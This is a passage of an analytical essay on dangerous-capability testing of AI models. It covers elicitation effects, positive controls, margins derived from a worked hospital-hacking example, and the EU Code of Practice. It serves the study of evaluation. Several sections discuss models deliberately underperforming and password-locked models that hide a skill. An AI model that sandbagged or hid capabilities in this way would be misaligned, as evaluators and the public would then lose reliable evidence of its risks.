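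Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the lower-bound view mathematically. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, y, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Because they assume there are no false alarms, the estimate can be too low but never too high. The sensitivity of the tests at each level is r(y). If a model's true level is y_t, the probability that the tests detect nothing above some lower level a is

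exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from u = a to u = y_t

In one illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Even if the tests have fairly low sensitivity at every level, their chance of missing a model that reaches level 10 is just under 0.1. But if evaluators have built few tests for dangers above level 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1, the chance of missing the model rises to 0.4. If the threshold is also above the level where testing drops off, the chance exceeds 0.8. Evaluators who concentrate on easy tests may therefore learn little about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

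Under the same formula, failures could establish an upper bound. If sensitivity is a constant k, evaluators can exclude, with 95% confidence, any level more than 3/k above the highest one they detected. With a sensitivity of 2, the bound is 1.5 units above that level, but with a sensitivity of 0.1 it is 30 units above, which is useless on a 10-unit scale. Bova and colleagues leave estimating what models cannot do to future work, and acknowledge that it is usually hard to quantify how well tests detect danger. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when evaluators have no independent measurement of their tests' sensitivity.

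### How much elicitation changes the result

Studies from 2026 show that the effect of better elicitation on a model's score ranges from very small to very large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and let them submit repeated answers. The table shows the average improvement from the usual budget to the largest one the researchers tried.

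| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

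The software gains were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they didn't. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so evaluators who withhold that information from a model may underestimate the danger.

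Cyberattack tests show some of the clearest benefits from larger token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, reports that models in AISI's tests solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a danger threshold. The average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000, which an evaluator and many attackers could easily afford.

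On a simulated corporate network, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model completed this network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who limited each attempt to less than that could have run the test thousands of times and seen only failures.

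A change in settings can matter as much as a larger budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

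The effect was larger with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Before OpenAI published its finding, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays of two models that scored below 1%. Even close study of failures may not reveal how well a model would do with different software.

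ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare models under the same conditions. Its co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers it fair to use general settings available to every user, but not software designed for the benchmark. This is sensible for comparing models, but attackers can build whatever software suits their task. AISI acknowledges that one of its cyber tests uses a token limit and a simple scaffold that artificially lower success rates, so that it can compare results across models. Evaluators should not reuse such a test to show that a capability is absent.

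Some scaffolds have made little difference. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models. It measured how long a software task each model could complete, based on the time a human would need for the task. Neither specialised product was clearly better, and giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. METR had found no major improvement in earlier comparisons either.

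Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found larger differences when testing five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by as much as 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. One scaffold had different tools from the others, which may account for part of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in data from another leaderboard that the choice of scaffold sometimes mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

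Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction for weak elicitation. They also cannot rely on the AI version of the constancy assumption, that a method that worked for one generation of models will work for the next. AISI found that older models often stopped improving early, while models released since November 2025 could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, so a budget that was once enough to measure nearly everything a model could do may now be too small.

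Evaluators can partly check this by plotting the success rate against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues consider further growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to the success rate. By this standard, all ten models they examined on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But a flat curve does not prove the model has reached its limit, because a different scaffold might raise the whole curve.

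### When elicitation can limit risk

Evaluators who only want to rule out misuse by particular people need to know the best performance those people could get from a model, not the best that anyone could ever get. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a test for this. A red team takes the place of the attackers, and the evaluators ask whether it has at least as much skill, labour and equipment. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each member is likely to be more skilled.

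Barnett and Thiergart agree in principle that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can bring out. But they doubt that current evaluators bring out capabilities well enough, and they think a well-funded state could do better. Their objection is therefore decisive against the claim that nobody can use a model for a dangerous task, but much weaker against the same claim about untrained individuals. It is also stronger when the worry is that a model will act by itself, since the model might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

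Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by testing versions of the model that the public cannot get, such as one with its safety training removed or one trained for the dangerous task. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex software. But outside evaluators may still depend on the developer's claims. METR's earlier finding that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

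Training is a powerful way to elicit a capability when evaluators have good examples and a reliable way to score the results. Redwood Research describes several ways it can fail, including when evaluators have too few examples or teach the model to imitate a human approach that suits it badly. On a set of AI research tasks, for instance, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model may also deliberately underperform, so ordinary improvements in tools and prompts may not reveal the capability.

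The comparison between evaluators and attackers holds only temporarily, because attackers can adopt new methods as researchers publish them. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating it protects the public if the developer can still restrict access. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back, and no red team can represent everyone who might modify them over several years. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends thorough elicitation before such a release.

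The published claim needs to include these limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. A developer should state the tools, number of attempts, token budget and users' skill level, and explain why likely attackers will not exceed those resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 75% for linking its elicitation to the resources of potential attackers, but said it should specify those resources and the computing power used for training.

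### What positive controls can establish

A positive control tests whether evaluators can find a capability they know is there. Studies of heart rhythm use moxifloxacin as a positive control. No single control is enough for an AI evaluation, because a test can fail at several points.

#### A model with a known capability

The most direct control is another model whose success rate on similar tasks is already known. Suppose that rate is 20%. Evaluators could run the control model 50 times and require at least five successes before trusting the test. If their elicitation works, the control will pass about 98% of the time. If weak elicitation cuts its success rate to 2%, it will pass less than 1% of the time. If weak elicitation only halves the rate to 10%, the control will still pass 57% of the time, so detecting this smaller loss reliably would take more runs.

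As in heart-rhythm studies, the control should not be too easy to detect, so its known success rate should be fairly close to the margin. Evaluators should also check that the rate they measure roughly matches the known one, just as the European Medicines Agency expects an established drug to show an effect of the usual size.

This control shows that the tasks, tools and scoring work for one model, but another model may need different elicitation. In the official ARC-AGI-3 results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. If evaluators had used Opus 5 as their control, they could have concluded that the test was working even though it missed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. For the most dangerous capabilities, there may also be no model known to have the capability, so evaluators would have to use harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

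Investigators who measure uplift could adapt the three-arm design by having one group work without the model, another use it, and a third receive help of known value, perhaps from an experienced scientist. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had no third group. If such help raised the success rate from 6.6% to 30%, a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 97% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would show that the trial could detect a large benefit, but not that it could detect a doubling of the success rate or that participants had used the AI model well.

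#### A model with a hidden skill

Researchers can also train a model to hide a harmless skill unless the user supplies a password, a method that Greenblatt and colleagues developed and Redwood Research discusses. Evaluators try to recover the skill without the password, then compare their result with the model's performance with it. If the model solves 20% of the tasks with the password and the evaluators get it to solve 18% without, they have recovered nine-tenths of the hidden performance.

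A control model with a deliberately hidden skill tests the elicitation method itself, whereas a control whose skill is not hidden might succeed without much effort from the evaluators. To make the test fair, the evaluators should not know how the researchers hid the skill. Several models with different skills and different ways of hiding them would provide stronger evidence than one.

However, all of these models underperform because someone designed them to, and evaluators may find it harder to recover a skill that is hidden for another reason. The method also applies only to skills that researchers can already observe, so it cannot show that evaluators would find an ability that nobody knows how to bring out. For example, recovering a hidden programming skill does not show that evaluators could have invented the scaffold that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results.

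#### Expert human performance

Before interpreting a result of zero, evaluators should have experts attempt the tasks with the same tools and instructions that the model will receive. If the experts complete them, the tasks are possible and the scoring can mark a correct answer as correct. Without this check, a broken task might look like evidence of safety.

But an expert's success does not show that the set-up suits a model. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but their success did not reveal that the official software was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. The software repeatedly erased the model's reasoning, whereas human players remember theirs from one move to the next. A human baseline can therefore confirm that the test is valid without resolving the main doubt about elicitation.

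#### Easier steps of the same task

Evaluators can also check whether the model completes the easier parts of a long task. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, has 32 steps. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Such results show that the model can operate the tools and that the software records its progress.

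They also help evaluators find out why a run failed. If every attempt stops at the first step, the cause may be a faulty connection, a refusal or a lack of skill. If attempts fail at many different points, a single broken step is less likely to be the cause. But success at the early steps does not show that the model had enough time or the right tools for the later ones.

#### Using the controls in a decision

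The European Medicines Agency wants companies to plan their assessment of assay sensitivity in the trial protocol and report it with the results. AI evaluators should likewise decide in advance which controls to use and how much of the known capability they must recover. Evaluators should also vary how they elicit the capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists a lack of such variation among the faults that make evidence insufficient.

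If a control fails, the evaluators should report the question as unresolved, however low their upper bound is. They can then repair the set-up and test the model again on fresh tasks. In the example with 300 trials, a control that lost as much performance would almost certainly have failed within 50 runs, before the evaluators began the main test. But if the weak set-up affected only the new model, the control would have succeeded and the evaluators would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

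## Deriving a margin from a hazard threshold

Thorough elicitation and working controls make a test result more trustworthy, but evaluators still need a margin to compare it with. They have no placebo-controlled trials to derive one from, so they have to start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to a test score.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level is the hazard threshold, and the margin has to be lower because a test may understate what people will eventually do with the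 model.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model is too poor at breaking into hospital networks to be much use to criminals without specialist skills. Evaluators build a large set of practice networks that resemble real hospital networks. They give the model as many attempts at each network as a criminal group could plausibly make, and count each network as one trial. The figures in this example are invented.

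### The harm and the tolerable risk

The evaluators need to know who would cause the harm, who would suffer it, and what period and unit to use when measuring it. In the example, the harm is the yearly cost of successful break-ins at hospitals. A regulator has decided that the model may add at most $90 million a year to the expected cost.

Few developers work from a limit like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance because its framework mentioned only "severe public safety risks". Lawmakers in California and New York have been more specific and, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets the severity, but evaluators also need a probability.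 A 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss has an expected cost of $10 million a year, compared with $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance.

Regulators in other industries limit how likely a given harm may be. As Koessler and colleagues report, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once per billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so a regulator who follows precedent still has a wide range to choose from.

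The amount of risk a limit allows depends on which hazards and what period it covers, as well as on its size. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. An AI developer that split one risk into ten scenarios and compared each with the full limit could accept ten times the intended risk. A limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

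Surveys, cost-benefit analysis and the risks people accept in daily life can all inform the limit, but choosing it remains a value judgement.

### The capability at which the risk is reached

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by comparing the expected harm with and without AI:

extra harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

N is the number of attacks attempted each year, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. If there are several kinds of attack, the evaluators add up the results.

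In the example, unskilled groups attack 50 hospitals a year and succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs $10 million. If the model raises only the success rate, the extra harm reaches the limit, in millions of dollars, when

(50 × P × 10) − (50 × 0.02 × 10) = 90

which gives P = 20%. This is the hazard threshold. If easier attacks also attracted more criminals and doubled the attempts to 100, the threshold would fall to 10%. The way a developer releases a model therefore affects the margin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower for restricted access and can be higher for published weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

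Historical records are most useful for the baseline, although the figures vary widely. The paper uses an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly global cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. There is much less evidence about how AI changes the number of attacks or their chance of success, and for these the paper uses its authors' own illustrative values. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support any numerical threshold.

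Experts can estimate the missing values more reliably if they consider one part of the problem at a time. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask for separate estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage and the resulting damage. Experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of possible harm.

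To test the review process, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can recognise a bad estimate of a familiar risk, although only one person was tested. It is weaker evidence that experts can recognise bad estimates for a new model, which nobody has experience with.

### From real attacks to test scores

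The hazard threshold describes attacks on real hospitals, but the evaluators can test the model only on practice networks. They need to know how a model that could break into 20% of real hospitals would score on the test.

A pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, shows how uncertain this step can be. It used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Cybersecurity experts were told that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve even the hardest exercises.

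The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about what the exercises measured. One group thought that a model able to solve hard exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware development was too messy for isolated exercises to reveal much. For a model able to solve an exercise that took the fastest team about four hours, the final estimates of the chance of success were 55% to 60% in the first group and 33% in the second. If a regulator wanted to keep that chance below 50%, the first group would set the capability threshold below this exercise and the second would set it above. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task, but adding experts might not resolve the disagreement between the groups.

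Direct comparisons would be better evidence. Evaluators could have the same professionals attack the practice networks and, with permission, real hospitals. For biology, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls the link between test performance and potential harm "poorly understood". It proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", which are results from cheap tests that track how much a model helped people in a laboratory trial. Researchers could then use the cheap tests to assess later models and repeat the laboratory trial only occasionally. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a laboratory trial with adequate statistical power costs millions.

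Even a validated proxy leaves considerable uncertainty. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy task should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 before evaluators apply its results to less similar ones. R² is the share of variation that the prediction explains, so a proxy that barely met this standard would leave three quarters unexplained. The relationship between proxy scores and real-world performance may also change abruptly. SecureBio points out that coding agents became widely useful suddenly, once they were good enough for real work, even though benchmark scores tend to rise more predictably.

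Evaluators should therefore translate the hazard threshold into a range of scores. Suppose they estimate, from the comparisons and expert estimates, that a model able to break into 20% of real hospitals would break into 20% to 45% of the practice networks, which are easier because nobody is watching for intruders. They allow for error in the proxy by using the lowest score in the range, 20%.

### Allowing for elicitation and later tools

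A model that scores 20% has already reached the hazard threshold, so the margin must be lower. The evaluators think skilled users might get twice the success rate the evaluators do, so they halve the margin to 10%. They also expect new tools to double the success rate during the year the claim is meant to cover, so they halve the margin again to 5%. A model that scores just under 5% on the test could then reach nearly 20% when skilled users run it with the new tools.

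Evaluators can support the elicitation discount by comparing their results with those of a separate red team that has more time and better tools. They can estimate the discount for later tools by retesting models from a year or two ago with current software and measuring how much the scores have risen. The results may vary a lot between models. A twofold discount would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at exploiting software flaws when Project Naptime gave it a better scaffold. Using past gains to predict future ones also assumes that the pattern holds, which is another form of the constancy assumption in drug trials.

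With a margin of 5% and a 5% significance level, the binomial test requires 59 trials with no successes, or 124 trials with at most two. The table shows the results for other discounts. A discount of 4 means the evaluators divide the margin by four instead of two.

| Elicitation discount | Later-tools discount | Margin | Trials with no success | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Trials with at most two successes | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% |
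|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 14 | 87% | 30 | over 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 5% | 59 | 55% | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.5% | 119 | 30% | 250 | 54% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5% | 119 | 30% | 250 | 54% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25% | 239 | 9% | 502 | 12% |

Doubling either discount doubles the number of trials and makes a model with a true rate of 1% much less likely to pass. To restore that model's 87% chance of passing when the margin is 2.5%, evaluators would need about 575 trials and would allow up to eight successes. The choice between a discount of 2 and one of 4 can therefore matter more than any of the statistical choices, although it rests on weaker evidence.

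The elicitation discount gives developers a reason to elicit well. If the evaluators in the example improved their methods enough to match skilled users, they could drop the discount and use a margin of 10%. A model that had scored 1% would then score 2%, but the test would need only half as many trials to give it the same chance of passing as before.

The discount for later tools should depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that controls access can repeat the test every few months. If it publishes the weights, the discount has to cover everything users might add for as long as they keep using the model.

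### Choosing the error rates

SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a biological risk is much worse than a false alarm, because it could lead to a catastrophe. Vaccaro and colleagues also consider a missed danger the worse mistake. They recommend at least 95% power at a 5% significance level because they are discussing superiority tests, where low power means a dangerous effect is more likely to be missed. In a non-inferiority test, the significance level limits the chance of passing a dangerous model, so a strict evaluator should lower it instead of raising the power.

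At a 1% significance level, the developer in the example needs 90 trials with no successes, or 165 with at most two. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass the first test 40% of the time and the second 77% of the time. To give that model at least a 95% chance of passing at the original 5% significance level, the developer can run 181 trials and allow up to four successes, which gives a 96% chance.

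If a regulator has already chosen very cautious discounts, it may not need a stricter significance level as well. The 5% error rate applies to a model whose true success rate on the test is exactly 5%. A model with a true success rate of 10%, which is only half the hazard threshold, has about a 0.02% chance of passing the test with 124 trials.

### What to write down before testing

The evaluators should record each decision, its basis and what would make them reconsider it. For the hospital example, the record might contain the following.

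| Decision | Value | Main basis | Reason to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerable extra harm | $90 million a year | Regulator's judgement | Change in law or policy |
| Hazard threshold | 20% of real attacks | Incident records for the baseline, expert estimates for the effect of AI | More attacks, or better hospital defences |
| Equivalent test score | 20%, the lowest in a range up to 45% | Professionals' results on real and practice networks, expert estimates | New evidence about how practice and real networks compare |
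| Elicitation discount | 2 | Comparison with a separate red team | A new method that more than doubles scores |
| Later-tools discount | 2 | Retests of older models, expert forecasts | Twelve months after release |
| Pass rule | At most 2 successes in 124 trials | Relative cost of each mistake | Only for a new test on fresh tasks |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI safety institutes run a secure register for such plans, with independent review of the methods before data collection begins.

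### What the European Union asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to this procedure than most company policies. The Code is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can use its Safety and Security chapter to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a guest commentary, welcomed the final text for turning the law's high-level requirements into concrete standards. For margins, those standards describe a concrete procedure but contain no numbers.

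For each major risk, companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain how these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin when they apply them. The margin must account for improvements in capability after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and the possibility that safeguards will fail. The first two correspond to the discounts in the hospital example. The third matters when a company relies on safeguards as well as on a lack of capability.

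The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but doesn't specify its size, a confidence level or a statistical test. Companies may also express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could therefore comply with a margin that nobody can compare with data, even though its capability tiers must be measurable.

It is also unclear whether the company must fix the margin before testing. It must include its acceptance criteria in its general safety framework, which it has to finalise at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must also describe the safety margin in a separate report to the EU's AI Office before release. The company could meet both deadlines after seeing the test results. However, it must log changes to its framework, so the AI Office could find out if the company had relaxed its criteria late in the process.

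Other parts of the Code are stricter. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Its report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The last column in the table above is for these conditions.

The Code's appendices, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, add rules for testing. Evaluators must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. The Code lists using large enough samples and measuring statistical power as ways to demonstrate sound results, but these are only examples, so a company could choose other ways.

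#### Comparison with a reference model

Companies can avoid some of the Code's requirements, including outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", and the company may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk. This is a non-inferiority comparison, but the Code does not define "negligible".

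Under this wording, a company could benefit from running an imprecise test. Suppose the reference model breaks into two of 124 practice networks and the new one breaks into six. The difference is not statistically significant, so the company could argue that it is within the margin of error, even though the new model succeeded three times as often and would fail the test against a 5% margin. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that uncertainty should count against the new model. A clearer rule would require the upper bound on the difference to be below a stated limit.

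The Code handles gradual drift better. A reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an earlier one does not seem to qualify as the next reference, which prevents a chain in which each model relies on the one before. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time if the reference lost its status because it proved dangerous. The exception for older models is also generous, because a company can use one as a reference without a full assessment if it knows the model well and has no reason to think the risks unacceptable.

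### How much the margin depends on guesswork

The most serious objection to a derived margin is that it looks more precise than it is. Estimates of rare catastrophes can differ widely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study estimating that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other researchers disputed even that range because it required so many assumptions.

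The hospital example is just as sensitive. If the number of attacks and the cost of each success are both twice the estimates, the hazard threshold falls from 20% to 6.5%. If both are half the estimates, it rises to 74%. With the same discounts, the margin could be anywhere from 1.6% to 18.5%.

Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and recommend using them to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them. But developers who avoid numbers face the same uncertainty, and their readers cannot see how large it is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that quantifying the parts of a threshold makes it easier to test and defend. Murray, Barrett and their co-authors add that people can check a numerical prediction against later events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, researchers know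 to revise the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Evaluators can also make the margin too small by adding caution at every step. In the example, they took the lowest plausible test score and then applied two generous discounts. If they had used the middle of the range, 32.5%, and central estimates of 1.5 for each discount, the margin would have been about 14%. The fixed-margin method for drugs also accumulates caution, which is why industry statisticians preferred the synthesis method. AI evaluators could likewise combine the ranges in a simulation and apply caution once, for example by choosing a margin that has a 95% chance of being low enough. This works only if the experts give honest and sufficiently wide ranges, so separate discounts are probably safer until evaluators have a record of how accurate those ranges are.

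### When the test or the world changes

Models eventually solve nearly all the tasks in most benchmarks. Any model that solves most of the tasks will fail to meet the margin, so a saturated test clears neither dangerous models nor safe ones. This gives the developer a reason to replace it with a harder test. The replacement can be legitimate if the old tasks turned out to require only part of the dangerous skill. But it can also have the same effect as widening the margin, since a model that scores 60% on the old tasks might score 2% on the new ones.

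To prevent this, the evaluators should translate the hazard threshold into a score on the new test before running the new model on it. They can use older models to check the translation. SecureBio points out that measurements remain comparable across generations as long as successive tests and models overlap. If a model at the hazard threshold would score 20% on the old test and 4% on the new one, a margin of 5% on the new test would be too high even before any discounts.

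Changes outside the laboratory can also make a margin obsolete. Better defences at hospitals would raise the hazard threshold, and more attackers would lower it. Other developers' models complicate the baseline, because criminals who already have a capable model gain less from a new one. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take expected competition into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

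A strict limit can become meaningless if the baseline rises with each new model. In the example, the regulator lets a model add $90 million a year, equivalent to raising the success rate from 2% to 20%. If 20% then becomes the baseline for the next model, the same limit permits a rise to 38%, and the model after that may reach 56%. The regulator should fix the baseline at a date before any of these models, or limit the total harm from all of them. If it updates the baseline because the world has changed, it should also decide whether the old limit is still acceptable.

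### When no feasible study can meet the margin

Suppose the evaluators can build only 40 realistic practice networks. If the model fails on all of them, the upper bound on its success rate is 7.2%, so they cannot claim it is below 5%. They should report the bound and say that the claim remains unproven. The European Medicines Agency asks the same of companies whose drug trials are too small to exclude an important difference.

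A developer that fails the one-year test can still make a narrower claim if it set out that option before testing. If it offers the model only through its own servers and repeats the test every three months, the discount for later tools only has to cover three months. Suppose retests of older models show that scores rarely rise by more than a quarter in that time. The margin for a three-month claim is then 20% / (2 × 1.25) = 8%, which requires only 36 trials with no success. This does not relax the standard, because the claim expires sooner and the developer must be able to withdraw the model.

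Failures at an essential early step might also show that the model could not complete a whole attack, and incident reports might show whether criminals are already using similar models successfully. If none of this is enough, the developer should treat the model as though it has the capability. It can then add safeguards, limit access or delay the release, and base its safety argument on those measures. This may be the right approach for now for biological weapons, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* could not derive a defensible number.

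This approach may restrict a harmless model because nobody can afford to prove that it is harmless. The developer or a regulator may decide that the benefits justify a release anyway. That decision can be reasonable, but the developer should not describe it as a finding that the capability is absent.

### Who should set the margin

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears the harm. Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk when those estimates determine whether they can release a model. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, writes that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". A company makes this decision whenever it releases a model, even if the level is left undefined.

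Regulators cannot derive the whole margin alone. Companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weaknesses, so it would make sense to divide the work. A regulator could set the tolerable risk after public consultation, and fix the baseline and the significance level. Independent specialists could estimate the hazard threshold and its equivalent on the test. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. The developer could propose the discounts and provide evidence for them, but the regulator should approve them before testing.

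Under the Code of Practice, the company makes most of these choices and has to justify them to the AI Office. If no regulator has set a limit, developers should still publish the level of risk they consider tolerable and show how they derived the margin from it. Anthropic's 2.8-fold and fivefold thresholds were useful because outsiders could examine the numbers. But a developer also needs to explain why its threshold is low enough. Critics can then dispute the estimated number of attacks or the discount for later tools, and work out how the margin would change.
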